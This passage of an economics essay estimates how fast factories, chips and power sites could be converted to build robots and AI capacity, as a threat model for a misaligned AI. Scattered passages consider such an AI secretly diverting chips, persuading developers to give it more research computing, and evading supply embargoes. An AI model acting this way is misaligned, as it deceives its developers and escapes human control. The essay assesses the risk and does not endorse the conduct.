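|---|---|---|
| Outside aerospace | 24 | 31 |
| Aerospace firm | 33 | 41 |

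Selling to an outsider lowered the price by about 10 cents and selling at auction by about 8, though the auction estimate is imprecise. Even a private sale to another aerospace firm brought only 41 cents. Much of the remaining loss probably came from the slump, since the firms best able to use the machines were shrinking too. For the same reason, Ramey and Shapiro regard the gap between insiders and outsiders as a minimum measure of specificity. By contrast, airlines were expanding between 1978 and 1991, and their used aircraft sold for about 3 per cent less than replacement cost, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. But aircraft are unusually easy to move between owners.

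Buyers also spent more than the sale price. They typically paid the auction company another 10 per cent, and they had to move and reinstall the machines themselves. A buyer who offered 30 cents may therefore have expected considerably more than 30 cents' worth of use.

Scarcity can remove the discount. Some of the machines were almost 50 years old and still sold for a large fraction of their original price, because other industries had started using that type after manufacturers stopped making it. If robot makers all wanted lathes at once and new ones took a year to arrive, the same used lathes might sell for as much as new ones.

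### Recovery rates across industries

Three plants in one shrinking industry are a small sample. Kermani and Ma, in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, extended the measurement to nearly 50 industries using American bankruptcy records. A firm reorganising under Chapter 11 must estimate what its assets would bring if it closed and sold everything over six months to a year, and specialist appraisers commonly make these estimates. In about 400 cases between 2000 and 2018, buildings and equipment in the average industry were expected to bring 35 per cent of their book value after depreciation. For aerospace equipment the estimate was 32 per cent, close to the 28 cents on the dollar in Ramey and Shapiro's actual sales.

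| Industry | Share of value recovered from buildings and equipment |
|---|---|
| Transport services | 62% |
| Electricity and gas | 50% |
| Primary metals | 43% |
| Machinery | 36% |
| Electronic equipment | 35% |
| Health services | 23% |
| Restaurants | 19% |
| Clothing shops | 8% |

The industries that grow in the housing economy recover less of their assets' value on resale than those that grow in the machinery economy. Shops do badly partly because many rent their premises and own little except the fittings. But machinery and electronics makers would also lose about two-thirds of the value of their equipment, so the machinery economy would not be easy to repurpose either. Its advantage is what its factories already make. A high recovery rate also does not show that an asset could help to make robots. Hotels recover 50 per cent, presumably because somebody else can run them as hotels.

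Kermani and Ma tested whether physical characteristics explain these differences. They measured how much equipment costs to transport, how fast buildings and equipment wear out, and how much of their production cost goes into design, which is a rough guide to customisation. Together with the balance between equipment and buildings, these measures account for almost 40 per cent of the variation between industries. They estimate that removing customisation would raise the average recovery rate by 58 percentage points, removing transport costs would raise it by 12, and removing wear by 11, so that without all three, owners would recover roughly the full value. No real industry owns assets like that, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but made-to-order design appears to be the main obstacle to recovering value.

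Market conditions matter much less in this sample. When an industry's sales grow 10 percentage points faster, its recovery rate rises by only about 1.5 points. This is good evidence that distressed markets are not the main cause of low resale values. But the booms and slumps in the data are mild compared with the collapse in demand for military aircraft or a worldwide rush to build robots.

Selling a company in pieces also destroys the value of having people and equipment that already work together. The median bankrupt firm in the sample was worth about twice as much as a going business than its assets would have brought if sold separately. An AI that took over a working factory with its staff would keep some of this value, which piecemeal auctions do not measure. Buying machines second-hand would also be slow, because firms rarely sell many. Even in years when a company sold some buildings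 or equipment, the proceeds usually came to less than 1 per cent of its stock of these assets.

Kermani and Ma also report recovery rates for patents, licences and other intangible assets, some of them above 100 per cent. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, argue that these rates are too high because they include proceeds from assets that never appeared on the companies' balance sheets. Their criticism does not affect the figures for machines, but it weakens any suggestion that purchased knowledge moves between firms as easily as equipment. Neither set of figures covers the tacit skills that Lee expects to be hardest to replace.

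### A plant bought for 100

Suppose a company spends 100 on equipment for an aircraft-parts plant and has to sell the equipment almost immediately. At Ramey and Shapiro's average rate, it gets 28, so it needs another 72 to build the same capacity in another industry with new equipment. If it waits ten years to sell, wear reduces the equipment's replacement value to about 46, by their estimates, and the sale brings in about 13.

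Selling old equipment adds nothing to the economy as a whole, so what matters is how much work the equipment can do for its new owner. If the resale price is a fair guide to that, equipment that cost 100 does the work of purpose-built equipment costing 28, and the economy still has to make the other 72. If the price was low only because the seller was in a hurry, the economy has to make less than 72. It may have to make more if nobody at the auction had the new use in mind.

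As with the salvage in Binder's model, even a large loss of this kind causes only a short delay in a fast-growing economy. If an AI redirected old equipment equal in value to all the equipment already making capital goods, the useful stock would rise by 28 per cent at 28 cents on the dollar. New investment would achieve the same increase in about four months at a growth rate of 0.71 a year. If the old equipment were perfectly suited to its new use, it would double the useful stock and save just under a year. The mismatch therefore reduces the time saved by between seven and eight months.

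Fast growth also makes it more worthwhile to use poorly suited machines at the start. An economy growing at 0.71 a year doubles in about a year, so a machine that does half the job today is worth as much as a perfect one that arrives a year later.

### Short-run and long-run substitution

Firms can also respond to a shortage by changing their mix of inputs. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. At an elasticity of zero, firms must use inputs in fixed proportions, as in an input-output table, so extra labour cannot make up for missing fuel.

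Energy has been close to this case in the short run. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, find that American data imply very little short-run substitution between energy and the combination of capital and labour. A factory with an inefficient furnace has to keep fuelling it or shut it down. But energy-saving innovation rose sharply after oil prices jumped in the 1970s, and over decades the economy came to produce much more from each unit of fuel. Their global model in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) has the same pattern, with volatile prices in the short run and a fairly stable share of spending going to the resource in the long run. Casey (2017) obtains both the short-run and long-run responses from a putty-clay model, in which existing equipment needs a fixed amount of energy but new equipment can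 be designed to need less.

The long run in these models is the time needed to invent better equipment and install it. An AI that was good at research might shorten the invention considerably, but it would still have to build the equipment. This also affects how to read Binder's transition times, because his model keeps recipes fixed for several years, and in that time a real economy would probably find some substitutes for whatever was scarcest.

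### Germany without Russian gas

Germany had to find substitutes for Russian gas very quickly in 2022. Russia had supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas before it invaded Ukraine that February, and Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by sea. In March, the economists Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and several co-authors forecast that a complete cut-off would reduce German output by 1 to 3 per cent in the first year, compared with no cut-off. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 per cent. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cut-off could destroy the country's prosperity, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that did not work.

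Russia reduced deliveries in June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compares the forecasts with what followed. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20 per cent less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. The economy shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 per cent, but total industrial production declined only slightly.

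Moll and his co-authors were judging their own forecast, and nobody can observe how Germany would have grown with Russian gas. Still, a 12 per cent loss is plausible only if the economy would otherwise have grown extraordinarily fast. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that the forecast was right and attributes much of the success to good policy. Such models assume that higher prices reach the people who can save gas, which governments sometimes prevent.

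The March forecast rested on a simple calculation. If gas accounts for a share α of costs, the elasticity of substitution is σ, and a fraction r of the gas remains while other inputs stay the same, output relative to its old level is

Y = [α·r^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ−1))

Moll and colleagues show that when α is 1 per cent, as in Germany, losing a fifth of the gas cuts output by 20 per cent if σ is zero, but by only 2.7 per cent if σ is 0.05. The other figures in the table come from extending the calculation to deeper shortages.

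| Share of gas lost | Output lost at σ = 0 | Output lost at σ = 0.05 | Output lost at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 18% |

A little flexibility protects an economy well against a modest shortage but poorly against a severe one. Germany's shortage was modest because it replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from other countries. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, the machinery industry's share of output is 16 times what it is now, so an economy trying to move quickly toward that mix would be much shorter of machinery than Germany was of gas.

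Germany as a whole could replace gas more easily than many of its factories could. An engineer may be right that a process can't run without gas, but the firm's customers can still buy the product abroad. Some German producers imported gas-intensive inputs such as ammonia instead of making them. Moll and colleagues suggest that industry leaders overestimated the damage because they reasoned from single processes, though lobbying may also have contributed. Car makers had been similarly pessimistic about converting in 1940.

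Having time to adjust also helped. Switching a glass furnace from gas to oil takes time, but at least one German producer managed it within the period. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have survived even a cut-off at the end of March. Its gas stores were about 65 per cent full at the end of the following winter, and would still have been about 25 per cent full without the Russian deliveries between April and August.

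The German case supports the scale view's claim that economies adapt better than their industries predict, but it gives less support to the claim that they can quickly produce whatever a new owner wants. GDP held up partly because most of the economy used little gas, and a euro earned by a hairdresser counts as much in GDP as one earned by a chemical plant. A misaligned AI that needed chemicals would have cared about the 20 per cent fall in their production. An AI trying to expand production worldwide also could not rely on imports from elsewhere.

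If people tried to stop such an AI by cutting off one of its supplies, it could look for substitutes, as German firms did. An embargo that left it with four-fifths of what it needed might barely slow it down.

### What AI might change

An AI could reduce some of the costs that make used machines cheap. If it knew every machine's specifications and every workshop's needs, it could find a buyer in hours when a liquidator might take months. By Ramey and Shapiro's estimates, the better matching in a private sale added perhaps 8 cents per dollar of replacement cost to the sale price of machine tools.

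If customisation is as important as Kermani and Ma find, redesigning the product offers more. Manufacturers usually choose a product and then look for equipment that can make it. An AI could instead start from the machines in a car plant and design a robot whose parts those machines could cut and press. The robot might be heavier or clumsier than the best design, but factories could start producing it sooner.

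Even without AI, aerospace workers seem to have moved to new jobs with far less loss than the equipment did. A RAND study that Ramey and Shapiro cite followed Californian aerospace workers through the same downturn. Those who left their firms but worked steadily in the state earned on average 4 to 5 per cent less than before, although a quarter lost 15 per cent or more. The study could not follow people who left California, and wages are an imperfect measure of adaptability. AI instruction might reduce workers' losses further, as in Shulman's picture of workers with headsets. An AI that had to do without people would give up the most adaptable part of the old economy.

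Even with better information, a profiler could be too long for other uses, and a precise, low-volume machine would be unsuited to making millions of identical parts. Manufacturers can avoid some of this mismatch by planning ahead. One car company told Ramey and Shapiro that it paid 10 to 15 per cent extra for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure. If many firms did the same, an economy could become much quicker to convert even if its mix of industries barely changed.

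## Conversions toward AI and robots now under way

Since 2024, demand for AI has made many power sites and some factories more valuable in a new use, and their owners have started converting them. A misaligned AI would work with much the same equipment and suppliers, so these cases are in some ways a better guide than the wartime conversions. They also show which parts of an old business a new user wants.

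### Bitcoin mines and power connections

Bitcoin mining companies run halls full of computers that earn the currency by repeating one calculation trillions of times a second. The chips can do only that calculation, so they are useless for AI. The companies' valuable asset is the right to draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid, which a new data centre may have to wait years to get.

In June 2024, the American Bitcoin miner Core Scientific agreed to refit about 200 megawatts of its capacity for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers. IREN, another miner, announced in November 2025 that it would supply Microsoft with AI computing from its site at Childress, Texas, under a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion. It agreed to pay Dell about $5.8 billion for chips and related equipment, and built new liquid-cooled halls beside its mining halls. IREN could keep the halls at its older sites in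 British Columbia and swap the mining machines for AI chips, but in Texas it could reuse little except the land and the power connection.

Car-charging stations could be used in a similar way. On a July 2026 investor call, Elon Musk, chief executive of the car maker Tesla, said that its charging stations had about 7 gigawatts of power and that many could host boxes of AI computers (Tesla, 2026). About 7 gigawatts is more than 30 times the capacity of the computing centres where Tesla then trained its AI. But this was only a proposal, and the computers might have to slow down whenever drivers needed the electricity. Scattered boxes would also be better suited to answering customers' requests than to training a large model, which takes thousands of closely linked chips.

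The housing economy would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. It uses a lot of electricity but delivers it through millions of small connections to homes, shops and clinics. An AI there could find power for many separate computers more easily than for one large training centre.

### Tesla's robot line

The closest current counterpart to Shulman's car plants making robots is Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. On 28 January 2026, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would stop making its Model S and Model X cars and use the space to build Optimus, a humanoid robot (Fortune, 2026). Tesla was giving up little, since the two models sold about 30,000 a year from a line that could make 100,000 (Digital Today, 2026). The City of Fremont (2026) noted the same day, in *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line*, that the plant's much busier Model 3 and Model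 Y lines would continue.

The last of the old cars left the line on 9 May, according to EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026). Dnistran reports in *See How Tesla Tore Down The Model S Factory To Build Robots* that workers then stripped out the line in 46 days. Tesla was installing the new equipment in July, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). On 21 October it announced that production had begun, later than the late July or August start Musk had hoped for. The first robots therefore appeared within nine months of the decision, about as long as General Motors took to switch to naval aircraft in 1942.

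High-volume production is much further off. Tesla disclosed no output figure in October, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026), and Tesla Mag's *Optimus* still listed the number of robots as unknown on 8 November. Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk hopes to reach that rate by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). Even if he succeeds, the conversion will have taken about 23 months.

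Tesla kept mostly the floor space. It replaced the assembly equipment, and the car's suppliers were of little use. "There's really nothing from the existing supply chain that exists in Optimus," Musk said in January (Fox Business, *Tesla ends production of Model S and Model X vehicles*, 2026). On the July call, he said that a new electric car can use wheels, mirrors and glass from established suppliers. Tesla had to develop suppliers for the robot's parts or make them itself.

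Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits output. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla's managers consider the hand, with its custom gears and need for long-term reliability, the hardest piece of hardware. Shulman had also identified hands as the scarcest component. China's limits on exports of rare-earth magnets are another constraint, according to a Russian news report, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

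All this makes Shulman's comparison by weight a poor guide to the speed of conversion, since much of a car's weight is in parts that a robot doesn't have. But Tesla's experience may not be typical, because Musk wanted investors to expect a slow start and Tesla prefers to design its own parts. Some car suppliers are already changing what they make. In November 2025, the German parts maker Schaeffler agreed to supply the robot company Neura with actuators, the motorised joints that move a robot's limbs.

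Tesla could reuse more of its software and knowledge than of its machinery. It develops software for both cars and robots at the same computing centre. It also plans to train the robots partly on recordings of its factory workers, so some of their skill may carry over even if they do not. This partly addresses Lee's worry about tacit knowledge, though a recording of someone fitting a door panel would do little to help a robot work out why a chip-making machine has drifted out of adjustment.

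The first robots will not do much useful work. Tesla intends to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks and collect training data before it relies on them in production. An AI starting from the same position might also have to use its first robots for training before they could do useful work.

Tesla has not published a separate cost for the Fremont conversion. It invested about $8.5 billion across the whole company in 2025. In July 2026, it expected to invest more than $25 billion that year, but it reportedly lowered the forecast to about $20 billion in October.

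Tesla is also building a larger robot plant in Texas. Site photographs suggest that it will have four giant casting presses of a kind Tesla already uses for car parts, according to *На заводе по выпуску роботов Tesla Optimus устанавливают гигантские прессы Giga Press* (2026). If so, this is recomposition rather than repurposing, because the presses themselves will be new.

### Batteries, memory chips and jet engines

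Conversion is easier when the new product resembles the old one. Several companies have converted car-battery factories to make large batteries for the grid and for data centres, because American sales of electric cars fell short of their plans. LG Energy Solution began making storage batteries at its plant in Holland, Michigan, in mid-2025. It had planned to build a new factory in Arizona, and using the existing site let it start about a year earlier.

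Ford announced a more drastic conversion in December 2025, saying it would spend about $2 billion over two years on a battery plant in Glendale, Kentucky, that had opened only that August. It expected the first output within 18 months and at least 20 gigawatt-hours a year by late 2027. The new cells have a different shape and chemistry, so Ford will probably have to remove some of the nearly new machinery. About 1,600 workers lost their jobs, and Ford planned to hire again once the plant was ready.

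Memory makers have kept more of their equipment. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of ordinary memory chips redesigned, stacked and wired together so that data can move faster. The early stages of production use much the same machines and workers as ordinary memory does, and the main additions are equipment for connecting, packaging and testing the layers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have all shifted production toward high-bandwidth memory, and in December 2025 Micron said it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, by the end of February 2026.

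The shift to AI memory soon affected buyers of ordinary memory. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory, the kind used for AI, takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. Each gigabyte of it therefore displaces about three gigabytes for phones and laptops. In January 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55 to 60 per cent in one quarter. Conversion within an industry can thus be quick and still leave a shortage, because the same factories cannot make more of the new product without making less of the old one.

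Used jet engines are being converted to power data centres, an unusual case because the equipment is moved to a new site. Makers of gas turbines have long waiting lists, so ProEnergy, a company in Missouri, buys used engine cores from large airliners, overhauls them and fits them with new parts to drive generators. By late 2025, it had sold 21 of these 48-megawatt units for two data-centre projects, about a gigawatt in all. The conversion works because a jet engine already burns fuel to turn a shaft. The number of retired engines limits how many of these units can be built.

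The table ranks these conversions by how much of the old operation stayed in use.

| Conversion | Land and power connection | Buildings | Machines | Workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory to AI memory | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
| Car batteries to storage batteries | Kept | Kept | Partly kept | Kept at some plants |
| Tesla's cars to robots | Kept | Kept | Mostly replaced | Unclear |
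| Bitcoin mines to AI data centres | Kept | Sometimes kept | Replaced | Unclear |
| Jet engines to generators | New | New | Core kept | New |

In these conversions, mining companies contributed a power connection, and Tesla contributed a building on a site where it already had permission to manufacture. Any machines that carried over were specialised and made a new product similar to the old one. None of the conversions depended on the general-purpose machine tools that the scale view relies on.

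But these owners could buy new equipment, so they had little reason to adapt their old machines. The car makers of 1942 had to use what they had, and many of their machines turned out to be adaptable. An AI that was in a hurry, or that could not order equipment openly, would be more like the car makers.

### Capital that software can redirect

Computing is different because conversion takes almost no time. The same chips can do new work without any physical change, so a data centre used to answer customers' questions can switch to running AI experiments within minutes or hours by loading other programs.

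If a share s of a company's computing serves customers, switching that share to research multiplies research computing by 1/(1 − s). Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users. A complete switch would have raised its research computing by about 40 per cent. A company that used 60 per cent of its chips for customers could raise its research computing 2.5-fold. If its stock of chips doubled every year, the switch would immediately increase research computing by as much as 16 months of adding chips.

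Chips designed only to run finished models are less flexible. They may be poor at training new models, and training needs fast links between chips, which serving customers may not require. But much AI research now consists of running models to write code or generate practice problems, which these chips can do.

A misaligned AI could not usually make such a switch unnoticed, because customers would complain and revenue would stop. It might secretly divert a small share of the chips, or persuade its developers that more research was worth the lost sales. If the developers were already racing a rival, they might make the switch for their own reasons.

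Robots could become easy to redirect in the same way. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn reprogrammed robots that had fitted home buttons to iPhones to install microchips instead. Older robots could do only one job. If household and hospital robots eventually had capable hands and general-purpose software, an AI that controlled it could send them to work in factories. A housing economy whose growth had gone into robot carers would then be much easier to convert than one whose growth had gone into kitchens and waiting rooms.

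This weakens any policy based on which industry capital is used in, since the same robot counts as health-care equipment in one place and factory equipment in another. Such robots do not yet exist in large numbers. On the July call, Musk said that no humanoid robot could do general tasks, and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled.

Switching chips to research produces designs and software, but not robots or power stations. The AI would still need factories to make them. Even Tesla says it will run short of AI chips for its robots unless it builds its own chip plant. Tesla has ordered equipment for a small development plant in Austin and plans to start commissioning it in 2027.

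### Investment, robots and electricity

Company announcements are a biased sample. Firms publicise conversions when they expect investors to approve, usually before the work is finished, and say less about the ones they abandon. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because an outside developer had fallen behind on a data centre. Firms also choose which assets to convert based on profit. Tesla gave up the line that was two-thirds idle and kept the busy ones, so its record doesn't show how fast it could have converted the entire plant if ordered to.

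National figures avoid most of these problems and show much less change. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2024, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported by The Economist. Factories installed 542,000 that year, and the federation expected 619,000 in 2026. At that growth rate, yearly installations would double in about ten years. In Binder's model of an automated economy, machinery output doubles for the first time within months.

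Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses American data to follow 12 signs of an AI-driven transformation. As of 1 July 2026, the economy's mix was moving toward computing, but computers and related equipment had only regained the share of the value of business equipment that they held in the early 2000s.

That measure understates the change because it uses current prices, and a dollar's worth of computing equipment now does far more than it did in 2000. It also covers the whole stock of equipment, so even a large jump in one year's investment changes it only slowly. Electricity generation was growing slightly faster than its historical average, while total energy use was growing at an ordinary rate.

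The lab judges how unusual each figure is compared with the range expected from earlier data. It rates two of the 12 signs as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and concludes that no evidence is decisive so far. The two strong signs are the share of income going to owners of capital and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before recent AI. The lab compares them with their 2010 levels, so a trend that merely continues can eventually count as strong evidence.

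### Trammell's measure of self-replication

In an interview with Epoch AI, Philip Trammell, an economist who works on the Stanford tracker, described his proposal for a more direct test of whether machines are becoming able to reproduce without people. The test measures how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital and how much goes to workers, across the whole supply chain. He calls the capital owners' part the network-adjusted capital share.

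His example is a five-dollar cup of coffee. Suppose one dollar goes to the café's staff, one to its owners and three to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity. Those suppliers also pay workers, owners and suppliers of their own, so the three dollars have to be divided again and again.

Input-output tables make this manageable. If k lists the part of each industry's revenue that goes directly to capital, and A lists what each industry buys from the others per dollar of sales, the network-adjusted shares are

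n = k(I − A)⁻¹

The inverse adds up every round of suppliers in one step. In an industry that pays 30 cents of each dollar to capital, 30 to labour and 40 for supplies from firms like itself, capital receives 30 cents directly, 12 through the first round of suppliers, 4.8 through the second, and so on. The total is 0.3/(1 − 0.4), or 50 cents.

A share of 100 per cent would mean that nothing was spent on human work anywhere in the chain. Trammell says that "everyone on earth could die" and the product would still be made. This is close to Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, and the share could give some warning if chips or robots approached 100 per cent before the rest of the economy. Trammell also worries that dictators might no longer need the population's support if machines could make their weapons.

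So far, he finds no movement in that direction. The shares for American goods are "basically as flat as a board", and the semiconductor share has stayed at about half. In the Stanford tracker, the electronics share is likewise flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

The measure has two weaknesses. If a chip company with few rivals doubles its profit margin, capital's share rises even though the company employs as many people as before. And capital's share of a product could reach 99 per cent while the product still depends on a few engineers whom nobody could replace.

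A more serious difficulty is that national tables normally count the purchase of a machine as investment, not as one of an industry's supplies. If Trammell's calculation does the same, rent on a house could count as almost entirely capital income even though people had to build the house. A high capital share for one product would then not be enough, because the industries that make and repair its machines would also need high shares.

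The data also cover only the United States, although many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Detailed figures for semiconductors appear only every five years. Trammell says in the interview that he should have looked at countries such as Japan, where some industries are more automated, because methods that already work there could spread quickly.

People also still do the conversion work. They stripped the Fremont line and fitted out the mining halls, and no Tesla robot has yet done such work. About half of what Americans now spend on semiconductors eventually pays for human labour, so a misaligned AI that wanted more chips would need either those workers or machines that could replace them.

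## Estimates of robot production and of AI without human labour

Robots are the most likely replacement for those workers, and several people have estimated how soon factories could build enough of them. Their estimates range from a few million to a billion robots a year. They differ so much partly because some people compare the weight of robots with the weight of cars, while others count the gears in a robot's joints.

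### Shulman's first year

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Shulman told Patel that once AI could do any mental work, it would take less than a year to build enough robots to outproduce human physical labour. After that, the number of robots could double every few months.

People would do most of the manual work at first. Shulman supposes that hand movements make up about a tenth of today's work, because most people in rich countries sit in offices and even factory workers spend much of the day looking and deciding. If AI took over the thinking, a rich country could put about ten times as much labour into manual work. These workers would convert the car plants and build the first robots.

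The arithmetic behind his claim about the first year is right if the plants start at full speed. A billion robots working 168 hours a week would work as many hours as 4.2 billion people working 40, and the world has about 3.5 billion workers. But Tesla needed almost nine months to get its first robot out of one converted line. If output rose steadily from zero to a billion robots a year over two years, factories would have made only 250 million by the end of the first year and a billion by the end of the second.

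Shulman estimates the later doubling times from how quickly a robot earns back its cost. A $50,000 robot that did work worth, say, $200,000 a year would earn that back in three months. He accepts that this is too simple, because robots also need factories. A manufacturer usually spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years, but an industry that doubles every year has to build a new factory for each year's extra output, which raises the capital cost of a robot about tenfold. He expects mass production, better designs and the end of salaries to lower costs by about the same factor, so the robot would still cost about $50,000.

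The result depends on two rough factors of ten cancelling out. If costs fell only threefold, the robot would cost about $167,000 and take ten months to pay for itself. Shulman also values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall once robots were plentiful. Binder's tables avoid that problem and give a doubling time of about a year.

### A billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), calculates how many robots the world could make each year by converting its car production. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. That is the mass of 1.7 billion robots weighing 80 kilograms each. Todd assumes that conversion would be 50 per cent efficient, which leaves about 840 million robots, and he rounds this up to a billion.

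The calculation doesn't estimate when production would reach that capacity. Todd bases his figure of under five years on the Second World War, when car companies switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years. Without converting car plants, he expects it to take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion requires about 17 doublings. At one doubling a year, slightly slower than Tesla's fastest growth in car output, that would take about 17 years. At 30 per cent growth a year, which many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make growth two to ten times faster, so the 17 years might shrink to between two and nine.

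Todd also asks whether anyone would want so many robots. Humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each when he wrote. If the cost falls by a fifth with every doubling of output, as it has in solar power, ten doublings would bring it down to about $11,000. Spread over three years of continuous work, that is about 40 cents an hour, and maintenance might double it. Running the AI could at first cost as much as $10 an hour, but he expects that to fall by two-thirds a year. Robots at those prices would attract enormous private investment.

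Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, replied to Todd with what he called wild guesses. He thought that if people ran the programme like wartime production, output could grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years. He was thinking of combat aircraft, whose production rose about tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. But that record supports only one or two years of tenfold growth, not five. With two years of tenfold growth followed by yearly doubling, output would take 12 years to reach a billion.

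Kokotajlo expected robot production to reach a billion a year within about a year if superintelligent AI were in charge and governments waived regulations. In his example, the AI spends a week studying the records of the leading car and robot companies, then plans a refit that takes six months and yields a million robots a year. Output would have to grow another thousandfold in the remaining six months. If that growth came from robots building robots, they would have to double every 18 days, so the estimate makes sense only if the AI converts most of the world's car plants at the same time. As evidence that good management can greatly speed up work, he says that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. A fivefold speed-up would cut the 12 years to between two and three.

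Other readers doubted that weight was the right measure, since a robot has far more motors and joints than a car. Todd agreed that he should have allowed a factor of two for the extra processing. Kokotajlo thought the gap was small, because both products contain batteries, electric motors, sensors and chips, and robots don't need the giant presses that cast car bodies. Tesla's managers, however, found almost nothing in the car supply chain that they could use for robots.

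A commenter on Todd's site emphasised suppliers more than factories. Car plants depend on nearby firms that make pumps, seats and gauges, and a plant stops when any of them fails to deliver. Car assembly also tolerates errors that a robot's joints would not, and somebody would have to test and calibrate each finished robot. The commenter thought the change would take 20 years. The commenter gave no calculation for that figure either, but these points identify work that the comparison by weight leaves out.

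Repairs could also cost more than Todd assumed. One reader, flying to the factory city of Monterrey, Mexico, noticed that most of the other passengers were technicians going to service automated equipment. The reader calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average. Todd had assumed that a car's yearly maintenance costs about 10 per cent of its price. At 22 times that rate, servicing an $11,000 robot would cost almost $3 an hour. Robots would still be much cheaper than workers in rich countries, but people would have to do the servicing at first.

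### Counting gears instead of kilograms

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, Epoch AI) bases its projections on factories and parts. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them for research and publicity, and were doubling output every six months. It then supposes that robots become able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, so that money no longer limits production. In this scenario, human workers still run the factories, and robots do not yet help to build robots.

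Robot production first requires factories. Building a new one takes six to nine months in China if everyone hurries, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting a Western car plant takes six to ten months. Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, an American humanoid factory, to estimate how much floor space robot production needs. They discount its owner's target by 40 per cent and get about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars per square foot.

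That similarity weakens the comparison by weight. At 0.1 cars per square foot, making 90 million cars a year takes about 900 million square feet of factory. The same floor space would produce about 80 million robots a year, a twelfth of Todd's billion. RoboFab is a small, early plant, and later ones may well produce more robots per square foot. But they would have to produce about 12 times as many for the car industry's buildings to hold the production that Shulman and Todd have in mind.

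The supply of parts sets an even lower limit. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so most joints need a reducer, a compact gearbox that trades speed for force. The design that Denain and Rivière examine uses six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as those in the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year even if no reducers went to other uses. Robots with highly dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

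| Part | Humanoids a year that present world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Manufacturers could expand all of these. Making reducers requires micrometre accuracy but no clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Gear-cutting machines were among the tools that American factories ran short of in the 1940s, and their number grew almost sevenfold in five years.

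Batteries are not a serious constraint on robot production. Todd puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts, so a battery that lasts eight hours holds 2.4 kilowatt-hours. A billion robots a year would need 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries, and the world already makes 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Epoch AI. A suggestion Todd came across, that this many robots would take ten times the world's present lithium production, therefore seems too high.

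Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, three years after the jump in demand. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely.

| Estimate | Who directs production | Robots a year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Superhuman AI, using human hands | A billion | Under a year to outproduce human labour |
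| Todd | People | About a billion | Under five years |
| Kokotajlo | People, as in wartime | A billion | Five years |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligent AI | A billion | About one year |
| Denain and Rivière | People, with unlimited money | 5 to 10 million | Three years |

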